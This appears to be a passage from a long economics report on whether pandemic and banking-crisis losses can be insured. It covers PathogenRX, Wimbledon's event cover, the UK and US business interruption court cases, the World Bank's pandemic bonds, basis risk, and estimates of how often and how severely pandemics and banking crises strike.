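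Lending can also move to companies that the rules do not cover. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, found that American banks short of capital kept fewer of their corporate loans, and that investors such as funds bought the loans the banks sold. Loans held by buyers that could quickly lose their own funding had larger price swings in 2008. Institutions other than banks now hold about half of the world's financial assets, and many of them borrow from banks. Schwarcz (2018), in *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, complained that most of the rules adopted after the crisis apply to particular firms and do little to address markets. A charge on banks alone would therefore miss part of the risk and could push more of it out of regulators' sight.

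Regulation can also make banks more alike. Romano (2019) argued that when countries harmonise their rules, banks everywhere adopt the business strategies that the rules favour, and if those strategies fail, the damage is global. From 2001, for example, American rules required banks to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated mortgage securities. This encouraged many banks to buy the securities that later lost their ratings together. Romano's argument is a good reason to keep some variety between countries' rules and to set a simple minimum capital requirement that does not depend on estimates of risk. It is a weaker reason to require less capital, because banks with more capital can survive more of their regulators' mistakes.

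### Why no insurer pays to prevent a pandemic

Insurers often pay to reduce ordinary risks. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests vehicles. Pandemic prevention is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they have paid, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection of others. A laboratory that detects a dangerous virus early protects its funders' competitors as much as its funders.

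A single insurer has little incentive to reduce pandemic risk. Suppose better surveillance could cut the average annual pandemic loss, $110 billion to $150 billion, by a tenth, saving $11 billion to $15 billion a year. If insurers covered a tenth of lost output, together they would save $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, and a company with 1% of the market would save $11 million to $15 million. Competition would force it to pass most of that on to customers through lower premiums. In practice, insurers exclude most lost income from their policies, so they have even less to gain.

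Governments face a similar problem with one another. A country that finds and quickly reports a new virus helps the whole world, but its neighbours may respond by closing their borders to its goods and travellers. Poor countries also have more urgent uses for their health budgets. Each government therefore tends to spend less on prevention than would be best for all of them together.

### What prevention might save

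The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparing for pandemics, including at least $10.5 billion in additional international funding. Counting only lost economic output, the additional funding would pay for itself if it reduced expected pandemic losses by 7% to 9%, and the full $31 billion would do so if it reduced them by 21% to 28%. Both percentages would be lower if the calculation also put a value on the lives saved.

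Some proposals aim to stop new viruses reaching people. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) estimates that watching for animal viruses, managing the wildlife trade and cutting deforestation would cost about $20 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of the paper's low estimate for the value of the lives lost each year to viruses that come from animals. However, the comparison gives little indication of how many of those deaths the spending would prevent.

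Faster vaccines are easier to evaluate. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled what would have happened if a vaccine had been available 100 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, instead of the roughly 330 days that the first widely tested vaccine took. They estimated that the faster vaccine would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths, a benefit worth about $14 trillion. Most of that figure is the value of additional years of life, so it is not comparable with the income that firms lost.

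Speed would also require factories that can start production immediately. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated that $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that would pay for enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. They put the net benefit at more than $400 billion. Private companies have little reason to build this capacity because it would sit idle for decades, much like the capital insurers would have to hold.

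These estimates assume that scientists can find a vaccine. Covid-19 was a relatively easy target because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before 2020, but there is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of work. Preparedness is also hard to measure, and good laboratories are of limited use if officials ignore their warnings. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death tolls. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with better scores did have fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, though the United States remained an exception.

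Reducing the size of a pandemic would do much more to make it insurable than reducing its probability. Full private cover would cost an estimated $460 billion to $500 billion a year, and most of that would pay for capital. If better surveillance halved the chance of a pandemic, insurers would still need almost the same capital, and the price would fall by only 12% to 15%. If faster vaccines halved the loss, the price would also halve. Prevention could make the other solutions cheaper, whether private investors or taxpayers carry the remaining risk.

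### The Pandemic Agreement and the Pandemic Fund

WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding and the first of its kind, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the annex would ensure that countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and that they get rapid and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. This would address the incentive problem, because a country that reported a virus could expect something in return.

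The main dispute is over how firm that expectation would be. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported in September that nearly every regional group speaking at the start of a new round of talks raised the question of contracts. Without binding contracts, a poor country could share a virus and then wait behind richer buyers for the vaccine, as many did in 2021. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that negotiators also disagreed about which pathogens and laboratories the system should include, although delegates from rich and poor countries described the talks as calm.

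After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators now hope to put the annex to the Assembly in May 2027. Even if the annex passes, the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it, and the United States left WHO in January 2026. Fletcher (2026) reported in September, in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, that the United Nations General Assembly also appeared likely to approve a separate declaration on pandemics, but such declarations do not oblige anyone to pay.

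The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives poorer countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The Pandemic Fund (2026) announced that it had awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, bringing its total to 67. Over three rounds it has awarded $1.4 billion, while countries asked for more than six times the money available. Each year, its grants come to less than $0.5 billion, under 5% of the additional $10.5 billion that WHO and the World Bank thought necessary.

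The Pandemic Fund counts a much larger sum, $11.5 billion, by including $6.1 billion from international partners and $4.0 billion from the countries themselves. Some of that money might have gone to similar projects anyway. The Fund reports that by mid-2025, projects from the first two rounds had received only 45% of the promised international money and 21.5% of the countries' own contributions. Its *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) states that, by their own assessment, 71% of projects can detect, report and analyse diseases faster. Only a real outbreak would test those assessments properly.

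Research on vaccines and treatments has also slowed. Funding has declined for most pathogens and types of product, and most candidates have stalled in the first phase of human trials, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026). The 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, still depends heavily on American money. In August 2025 the American government began to cancel nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public first in 2020.

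Governments are also cutting health aid to other countries, and development banks are expected to fill the gap, partly with loans. Critics quoted in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) warn that poor countries will replace grants with loans whose terms are largely undisclosed. Loans are particularly unsuitable for disease surveillance because the borrower must repay the whole cost, while most of the people the surveillance protects live in other countries.

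## What happened to the pandemic cover that was sold

Some insurers and investors took on pandemic risk before 2020. Businesses could buy a policy designed for outbreaks, organisers of large events could insure against cancellation, and the World Bank sold bonds that would pay poor countries in a pandemic. Many firms also had ordinary policies whose wording could be read to cover a pandemic. These contracts are evidence of whether pandemic cover was scarce because few would sell it or because few would buy it.

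### A policy without buyers

In May 2018 the insurance broker Marsh launched PathogenRX to cover American businesses for losses from outbreaks at home or in their operations abroad. The reinsurer Munich Re carried the risk, and the epidemic-modeling company Metabiota supplied the forecasts. As Insurance Journal reported in *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018), customers could choose which expenses, places, diseases and parts of the year to insure. One available trigger for payment was Metabiota's Pathogen Sentiment Index, which measured public fear of an outbreak. This trigger suits hotels because guests may stay away well before a government orders closures.

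Marsh's president, Doyle (2020), told Congress that the company had designed PathogenRX for industries such as aviation, hospitality, gaming and retail. No company bought the policy after its launch, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020). By April 2020 risk managers were calling Marsh to ask whether they could still buy it. PathogenRX later disappeared from the market.

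PathogenRX shows that at least one private insurer was willing to cover income lost in a pandemic. It is much weaker evidence of how much cover insurers could have sold, because Munich Re could have used its other premiums and capital to cheaply back a few pandemic policies, but not thousands that all paid out at once.

The lack of sales also does not show why companies refused. They may have thought a pandemic unlikely, expected the government to help, or found the price too high. Full private cover for the output lost in a pandemic would cost roughly 10% to 11% of the insured sum each year if shareholders wanted an 8% return. A hotel group would then pay more than $1 million a year for $10 million of cover. If Marsh quoted prices near that, the cover lacked buyers partly because the capital behind it was expensive.

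### Wimbledon's cancellation cover

Event cancellation insurance pays an organiser when an event cannot take place for reasons outside the organiser's control. Before 2020, many insurers would include infectious disease for an extra premium. The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships, bought this cover after the SARS outbreak of 2003. It paid about £1.5 million a year, or roughly £25 million over 17 years, according to press reports. The club cancelled the 2020 championships on April 1 and expected to receive about £114 million, more than four times its total premiums. The payout was still well under half of its usual yearly revenue, which was about £290 million in 2019.

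The premium was about 1.3% of the payout, so the insurers would break even if a pandemic stopped the tournament once every 76 years. At the insurance industry's estimate of one major pandemic every 30 to 40 years, a fair premium would be roughly twice as high. But Wimbledon went ahead in 1957 and 1968, both years of influenza pandemics, so the insurers had some reason to think cancellations would be rarer than pandemics.

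According to Schanz and colleagues, insurers promptly paid legitimate claims for event cancellation, among other areas. Munich Re counted about €3.4 billion of Covid losses in 2020, with cancelled events among the largest causes. That December, Lau (2020) reported in *Munich Re to stop pandemic event cancellation cover* that the company was withdrawing the cover, and the All England Club could not buy the same protection for 2021.

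### Business interruption policies in the British courts

Insurers had not intended most business interruption policies to cover a pandemic. The usual policy for a small British firm paid only after property damage, but some policies also had clauses about disease or official closures, and insurers and customers disagreed about what these meant. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat their customers, brought a test case on 21 sample policy wordings from eight insurers. By the FCA's count, the outcome might affect 370,000 policyholders, who held 700 types of policy from 60 insurers.

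A typical disease clause covered losses resulting from a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that the few cases near any particular restaurant had not caused its loss, because the government would have ordered a lockdown without them. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021, ruling in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) that every case that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of it. A firm therefore needed to show only one case within the radius. The judges compared the situation to twenty people pushing a bus off a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it. Each person is a cause of the fall, even though the bus would have fallen without that person's help.

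Other clauses covered firms that could not use their premises because of action by a public authority. The court decided that a firm could claim even if it lost the use of only part of its premises, or could not carry on one of its activities there. An official instruction could also count as such action before it had legal force, if its terms were clear and mandatory.

The method of calculating losses mattered just as much. Most policies had a "trends clause", which adjusts the previous year's results to estimate what the firm would have earned if the insured event had not happened. Suppose a pub earned £100,000 in spring 2019 and nothing in spring 2020. If the lockdown had spared this pub, frightened customers might still have cut its earnings to £20,000. The insurers would have counted only that £20,000 as the insured loss. The court ruled that the comparison must leave out every effect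 of the pandemic, which makes the loss £100,000.

To reach this result, the court overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel. Under that decision, the owner could not recover income that the hotel would have lost anyway because a hurricane had devastated the city. Two of the judges who overruled it had helped to make it, Lord Leggatt as an arbitrator and Lord Hamblen as the judge on appeal. The FCA noted that British policies were now more likely to pay after storms and floods that damage a wide area.

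A 25-mile limit suits a local outbreak, which closes a few businesses in one town and leaves an insurer's other customers unaffected. After the ruling, insurers paid claims for the same national event on thousands of policies with such limits. They had in effect covered a common shock at prices set for individual risks.

The final figures in the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023) show that by March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 claims, an average of about £38,000. They had also made interim payments of £295 million on 1,074 larger claims that were still open. Two years after the judgment, about 88% of policyholders with accepted claims had received some money. The figures leave out policies for large businesses, so the full cost was higher, but the £1.7 billion counted is less than 1% of the fall in British output in 2020.

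Insurers paid less than they might have because the government was paying too. Under the furlough scheme, the state reimbursed most of the wages of employees whom firms kept on but could not use. Hotel and racecourse operators argued that this money should not reduce their claims. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* in April 2026. The policies required insurers to deduct any expenses that the firm saved, and without furlough the operators would have saved some wages by dismissing staff. The operators also argued that they would have received furlough money even without a local case of Covid-19. The judges replied that insurers had lost in 2021 with the same argument about causes, and that the operators could claim at all only because that argument had failed.

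Insurers had deducted an estimated £1 billion in furlough money from business interruption claims, according to Insurance Business' *Supreme Court upholds £1bn in furlough deductions from BI claims* (2026). Taxpayers therefore bore a substantial part of a loss that firms had paid insurers to cover. Public relief reduced insurers' payouts in this case, although insurers had feared that governments would increase claims by prolonging lockdowns.

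### Why most American claims failed

In the United States, most policies required "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. Restaurant owners argued that they had physically lost the use of their dining rooms, or that the virus had contaminated the surfaces. Most judges rejected these arguments because the rooms were unchanged and the surfaces needed only cleaning, not repair or replacement. Many policies also explicitly excluded losses from viruses, using a standard exclusion that insurers had introduced in 2006, after SARS.

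State regulators counted 201,285 claims for income lost to Covid-19 in 2020. Insurers closed 164,178 of them, or 82%, without payment. By April 2022 policyholders had filed more than 2,000 lawsuits. Federal judges dismissed most of the cases they decided, and insurers won more than 70% of decisions in state courts. One exception came in December 2024, when North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled for a group of restaurants, holding that an owner could reasonably read "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room because of a closure order.

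British and American firms suffered similar kinds of loss, but their chances of being paid depended on a few words in their policies that most owners had probably never read. Unclear wording was also a problem in France, where the financial regulator found that 4.1% of policies were unclear about whether they covered the pandemic, more than the 2.6% that clearly did. The other 93.3% did not cover it.

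By January 2022 insurers and reinsurers worldwide had reported about $44 billion of Covid-19 losses, according to the broker Howden, compared with the $107 billion that Lloyd's of London had forecast in May 2020. The reported losses were equal to about 1.5% of the fall in world output in 2020 and less than a third of what insurers lost to natural catastrophes in 2017. The industry survived easily, mainly because its policies had excluded most of the loss.

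### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Donors were slow to raise money for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. In response, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 to send funds quickly to the world's poorest countries. It had a cash window, which held donors' money for the Bank to distribute, and an insurance window, which offered up to $425 million of cover from July 2017. Donor countries paid the premiums.

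Investors supplied $320 million by buying two classes of bond, described in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, that worked like other catastrophe bonds with a parametric trigger. Insurance companies took on the other $105 million through swap contracts with the same triggers. Class A was safer because it mainly covered influenza, while Class B covered diseases that cause smaller, more frequent outbreaks.

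| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bond interest above the benchmark rate | 6.5% a year | 11.1% a year |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
| Paid for Covid-19 | $45.84 million | $150 million |

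An Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 and killed nearly 2,300 people, more than any other except the West African epidemic. The bonds paid nothing because their terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in Uganda. The cash window paid $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for an earlier one in 2018.

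Covid-19 met every condition for a payout, but slowly. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to cause at least 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries and at least 20 in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to confirm more than 20% of the cases. Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases in borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially. The twelve weeks, counted from December 31, 2019, ended in late March. Cases first met the growth condition on March 31, but the calculation needed two weeks of data, so the independent firm AIR Worldwide did not confirm the result until mid-April. On April 27 the Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and by September 30 it had transferred all of the money.

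Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, about 8.4% of the cover per year, and got back 1.8 times that amount. For every $100 invested, Class B bondholders earned a little over $30 in interest above the benchmark rate but lost the whole $100. Class A bondholders earned about $19 above the benchmark and lost $16.67, so they still did slightly better than the benchmark rate.

Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds would pay too late to contain an outbreak, and that the money would do more good spent on preparedness. The delay in 2020 proved her right about the timing. A fund manager whose firm held Class A bonds conceded that the aim of paying quickly "wasn't achieved", according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. Many poor countries also lacked the tests to prove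 they had cases.

Her other point is less convincing for a programme of this size. The premiums came to about $36 million a year, about 0.3% of the additional $10.5 billion that WHO and the World Bank later said was needed for preparedness.

The Bank replied that the insurance window was for worst-case outbreaks, that the cash window complemented it, and that it had chosen the triggers with WHO from historical data. It also said that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. But those figures imply a world total of about 750,000, which matches the count at the end of March. When the Bank allocated the money four weeks later, the world had nearly 3 million confirmed cases. The shortage of tests also makes the low count in poor countries hard to trust.

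Critics also objected to the size of the payout, which averaged about $3 million a country and less than 20 cents a person. In *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance*, Medders and Schwarcz (2022) considered this complaint unfair because the Bank had meant the bonds as a small pilot. They also argued that the bonds were not a real test of the market, since donors subsidised them. This is true of demand, because the countries with the cover paid nothing. But investors risked their own money and lost much of it, so the bonds did show that some people will sell pandemic cover at a price. The Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

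### When the trigger and the loss do not match

The Ebola outbreak in Congo illustrates basis risk, the chance that a parametric contract pays a different amount from what the buyer has lost. The trigger may not be met in a real disaster, as happened in Congo, or it may be met when the buyer has lost little. Delay is a related problem, because $1 million can do more in the first weeks of an epidemic than four months later.

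A buyer who suffers a loss that doesn't meet the policy's trigger is worse off than with no insurance. For example, suppose a restaurant owner has $500,000 and would lose $300,000 if a pandemic closed the business, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. A parametric policy pays $300,000 when its trigger is met, but it misses three in ten closures, and payouts in years without a closure are as frequent as these misses. The policy costs $9,000, which is 1.5 times the expected payout of $6,000.

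| Outcome | Yearly chance | Owner's wealth with the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure, no payout | 97.4% | $491,000 | $500,000 |
| Closure and payout | 1.4% | $491,000 | $200,000 |
| Closure, no payout | 0.6% | $191,000 | $200,000 |
| Payout without a closure | 0.6% | $791,000 | $500,000 |

With logarithmic utility, the owner would pay at most $9,000 for a policy that always matched the loss, but only about $7,700 for the parametric policy, a markup of 1.3. An owner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 4 would accept a markup of 6.8 for perfect cover but only 4.1 for the parametric policy. Basis risk can therefore drive away customers who want protection and would pay well above the actuarially fair price for it.

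A looser trigger would miss fewer disasters, but it would pay out more often and cost more. The World Bank's donors were already paying 8.4% of the cover each year for a contract that took almost four months to pay out. An ordinary policy pays for actual losses, so it has little of this basis risk, but British policyholders waited much longer for their money and most American claimants received nothing. A clear trigger at least helps the buyer avoid a lawsuit over what the policy means.

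### What is on sale in 2026

Munich Re has returned to the market with cover sold separately from other policies. In February, Munich Re (2026) announced the Pandemic Consortium, a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London that offers parametric cover to businesses. Its triggers use three events: WHO reports a new outbreak, WHO declares a public health emergency, and a public authority imposes restrictions in an area the policy covers. All three are public facts, so disputes like those of 2020 should be less likely. The restrictions also track a restaurant's losses more closely than a national death toll does, although they don't capture losses from customers who stay away by choice.

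The announcement gives no price, sales target or limit on the total cover available, but it mentions forecasts of a nearly 1 in 3 chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 within ten years, or about 4% a year. If every such pandemic triggered a payout, $10 million of cover would have an expected cost of about $400,000 a year before any markup. Wimbledon paid about a third of that rate for its cover.

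In November 2026, Munich Re and the broker Aon launched parametric pandemic reinsurance for clients in Indonesia and the Philippines (Willard 2026, *Aon and Munich Re launch parametric pandemic solution*). The companies describe it as the first of its kind (Bennet 2026, *Aon and Munich Re launch pandemic reinsurance solution*). Reinsurance could help local insurers offer pandemic policies they could not afford to back alone.

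Businesses can buy pandemic cover again, but the two product launches do not show how much they have bought. Both products depend on the same reinsurer, Munich Re. If both sell well, it could face claims from London, Jakarta and Manila in the same month, so it will have to limit its total exposure.

### Missing buyers or missing sellers

PathogenRX lacked buyers before 2020. After 2020, the All England Club and others wanted cover but could not find insurers to sell it. The insurers' argument fits the second period better. The $44 billion total, which stayed small because most policies excluded pandemics, also supports their argument. But companies that had deliberately covered cancelled events paid their claims and stayed in business.

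Investors accepted pandemic risk and paid by the agreed formula, which supporters of capital markets can cite in their favor. But the whole $425 million would have covered only about 0.01% of the $4.5 trillion loss forecast in 2020, and the buyers of the cover were governments.

The strongest argument for relying on the state is scale. Britain's furlough scheme cost about £70 billion, roughly forty times the business interruption payments in the FCA's count. But the World Bank's bonds show that a public body can choose a bad trigger. They also support the case for prevention, because they could not pay out until an outbreak had spread.

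Many firms probably ignored PathogenRX because they thought a pandemic was unlikely. Critics of public insurance could argue that firms expected a rescue, but few managers in 2018 could have foreseen relief on the scale of 2020. Now that they have seen that relief, the expectation of aid should have more influence on whether they buy cover.

Marsh and Munich Re could answer much of the question about demand by publishing their quotes since 2018, with the sum insured, the premium, the modelled chance of a payout and whether the customer bought. If firms turned down cover priced at 1.5 times the expected payout, the main problem was demand. If they were only offered cover at five times the expected payout, expensive capital was at least as important. The data would also need to include requests that insurers refused or cut back, because sales figures alone don't show whether a customer declined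 an offer or never received one.

Renewal rates would show whether firms still want pandemic cover as memories of Covid-19 fade. For a stronger test, researchers could offer similar firms the same policy at randomly chosen prices and record how many buy at each price. Repeating this in countries with different levels of public relief could also show how much firms are discouraged from buying because they expect the government to rescue them.

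## Whether the odds and the losses can be forecast well enough to price

To price a pandemic policy, an insurer must estimate the chance of a payout and its likely size. Researchers disagree widely about both. They have many more banking crises than pandemics to study, and some warning signs of banking crises have been fairly reliable.

### How often a pandemic like Covid-19 occurs

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely quoted estimate. It uses records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments changed their course. For the 182 with a known death toll and duration, it calculates intensity, the deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Intense epidemics were surprisingly common. Among the worst, doubling the intensity makes an epidemic only about 39%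 less likely.

Marani and colleagues then combined this pattern with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019. They estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as Covid-19, which was killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, should occur about once every 59 years. But the older epidemics had run their course without modern medicine, while lockdowns and quarantines had reduced deaths from Covid-19. Some models suggested that without these measures up to eight times as many people would have died in some countries. An epidemic eight times as intense as Covid-19 should occur only once every 209 years.

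The two figures imply very different premiums, because the expected cost of $10 million of cover is about $169,000 a year at 1 in 59 and $48,000 at 1 in 209. The second figure makes a fairer comparison with the historical record, but it applies the highest estimate of lives saved to the whole world. The first relies on official death counts, which the World Health Organization later estimated were about a third of the true toll in 2020 and 2021. The true odds probably lie between the two.

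Popular accounts can obscure the difference between yearly odds of 1 in 209 and 1 in 59. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* gives a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, and a 38% chance that someone born in 2000 would already have lived through one. In the paper it describes, 38% is the chance over a 100-year life, assuming yearly odds of 1 in 209. At 1 in 59, the chance over 100 years would be 82%.

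The rate also changes over time. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a 1-in-91-year event when it happened and is a 1-in-400-year event now, because their records show fewer new outbreaks. If environmental change tripled the number of outbreaks, such an epidemic would become a 1-in-127-year event. Their narrow margins of error, such as 55 to 64 years for the first Covid-19 estimate, mainly allow for mistakes in old death tolls and do not cover the choice between the 59-year and 209-year estimates or a future change in the rate.

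### Why the average death toll may never settle

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines the size of epidemics rather than their frequency. It lists 72 that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for 39% of all the deaths on the list, and without it the average falls to 3 million.

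They concluded that the largest tolls follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a toll x shrinks in proportion to

x^(−α)

where α is the tail index. Their estimate of α was about 0.62. Any value below 1 has a strange consequence, which a simplified example can show. Suppose losses come in only four sizes, each ten times the one before. The table compares an index of 0.62 with one of 1.5, setting the chance of the smallest loss at 1 in both cases.

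| Size of loss | Relative chance, α = 0.62 | Size × chance | Relative chance, α = 1.5 | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 5.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 14 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss size multiplied by its chance. With an index of 1.5, each larger size adds less than the one before, so the sum approaches a fixed number even if the table continues forever. With an index of 0.62, each larger size adds more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

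More data doesn't help an insurer in this situation. The largest loss in a record ten times as long is typically about 42 times as large, so the average loss is about four times as large. An insurer that charged the average of past losses, or any other fixed premium, would eventually face a loss larger than all the premiums it had collected.

Such extreme totals can arise from ordinary differences in how fast a disease spreads. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has no finite average. One case becomes about 4,000 in 60 days if cases double every five days, and about 33,000 if they double every four. A small error in the growth rate therefore produces a very large error in the total.

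*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) found the evidence for a power law inconclusive. A log-normal distribution, which has a long tail but a finite average, also fitted the same 72 epidemics well, and the power law matched its fit only for the 21 largest. Artificial data drawn from the log-normal passed Cirillo and Taleb's tests for an infinite average, as the real data had. The record also has large gaps, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

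### What a limit on losses changes

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb allowed for this by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world's population, then 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity. They fitted the power law on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the estimated average was 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the estimate was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million.

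These estimates appear too low for the fitted curve. The formula that gives 20.1 million already adjusts for the two thirds of epidemics with fewer than 200,000 deaths, and reducing 20.1 million to 7 million adjusts for them again. With only one adjustment, the average is about 57 million deaths for the large epidemics and 20 million for all epidemics, which is four times the average in the record.

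Corral's log-normal curve gives an average toll of about 14 million if world population limits it. With that limit, both curves put the average at about three to four times the historical one, so the dispute over whether the average is infinite matters less than it seems. But the average is still uncertain. If only Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter changes, by one standard error in either direction, the average for all epidemics ranges from about 5 million to 50 million.

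An insurer can write a much tighter limit into the contract. A policy that pays at most $10 million has an expected claim of at most $10 million times the chance of a payout, however heavy-tailed the distribution of deaths is. The claim that no premium is enough applies only to policies without a limit.

A model without an upper limit on losses can produce absurd results. Gründl and colleagues estimated an expected shortfall of $4.6 trillion for their policy for workers in jobs with personal contact, assuming one pandemic a century. Their estimate rose to $16.8 trillion for one every 50 years and $32.4 trillion for one every 20. Since the policy pays each worker $24,000, the last figure would require 1.35 billion claims, about eight times the American labour force.

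The increase arises because expected shortfall here covers only the worst 1% of years. It averages all pandemics if they occur in 1% of years, but only the worst fifth if they occur in 5%, and in that fifth the fitted curve produces impossible losses. If every pandemic cost the same amount, the expected shortfall would not change. The expected claim would still rise fivefold, from $240 to $1,200 per worker a year, so the frequency affects the premium.

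### Why lockdowns are harder to forecast than viruses

Death tolls are also a poor guide to lost income. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the 1957 influenza killed about 2 million people, equivalent to about 5 million in today's population. Governments did not close their economies in response, but in 2020 they did so for a disease whose final toll nobody yet knew. Researchers can estimate how diseases spread from hundreds of epidemics, but they have only one case of governments around the world closing businesses at the same time.

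Even within that one pandemic, the link between infections and lost work changed within months. In Gründl and colleagues' county data for February and March 2020, one more weekly case per 100,000 people was associated with about 29 more unemployment claims. From April to June it was associated with less than one, and from July to September the relationship disappeared. This was partly because firms that had already closed could not close again. An insurer using March figures to predict August losses would have been badly wrong, even with a perfect forecast of infections.

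The length of a pandemic also depends on decisions. Unlike a hurricane, which ends for physical reasons, a pandemic may end when enough people have been vaccinated. Gründl and colleagues note that the timing depends on investment in vaccines and on which countries get them first, neither of which their model can capture. An insurer can avoid part of the problem by capping the number of months it pays for.

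### What the record of banking crises shows

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 banking crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. To be counted, a crisis must generally involve both serious distress in the banking system and a large government response. The median shortfall in output from its earlier trend, added up over four years, was about 32% of one year's output in rich countries and about 11% in other countries. Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks may have caused some of these losses.

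Estimates of how often financial crises occur depend on definitions, as they do for pandemics, but they differ less. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) compared three lists of crises and found that the yearly chance of a new one in a given country was 2.6%, 3.6% or 4.0%, depending on the list. For the years and countries that all three lists covered, the range narrowed to 2.8% to 3.5%. At the median loss for rich countries, even the wider range implies an expected cost of only about 0.8% to 1.3% of output a year.

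For an insurer covering many countries, the 164 crises are less informative than 164 independent events would be. Laeven and Valencia describe them as coming in waves, such as the Latin American crises of the early 1980s, the Asian crisis and the crisis of 2008. The insurer would need to estimate how often a wave comes and how many countries it hits from only a handful of waves.

Payouts would also depend on how the contract defined a crisis. The database doesn't count the 2023 rescue of Credit Suisse as a systemic crisis, partly because central bank support reached 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities and the threshold is 5%. A contract with this trigger would have paid nothing when the country's second-largest bank failed.

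### Warnings and false alarms

Greenwood and colleagues dispute the claim, made by senior American officials who handled the 2008 crisis, that such events cannot be reliably predicted. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted a country as in the "red zone" when its credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its asset price growth was in the top third. They did this separately for business credit with share prices and for household credit with house prices. After a red-zone year, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

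They also tried a "yellow zone" with lower thresholds, which caught more crises but gave more false alarms.

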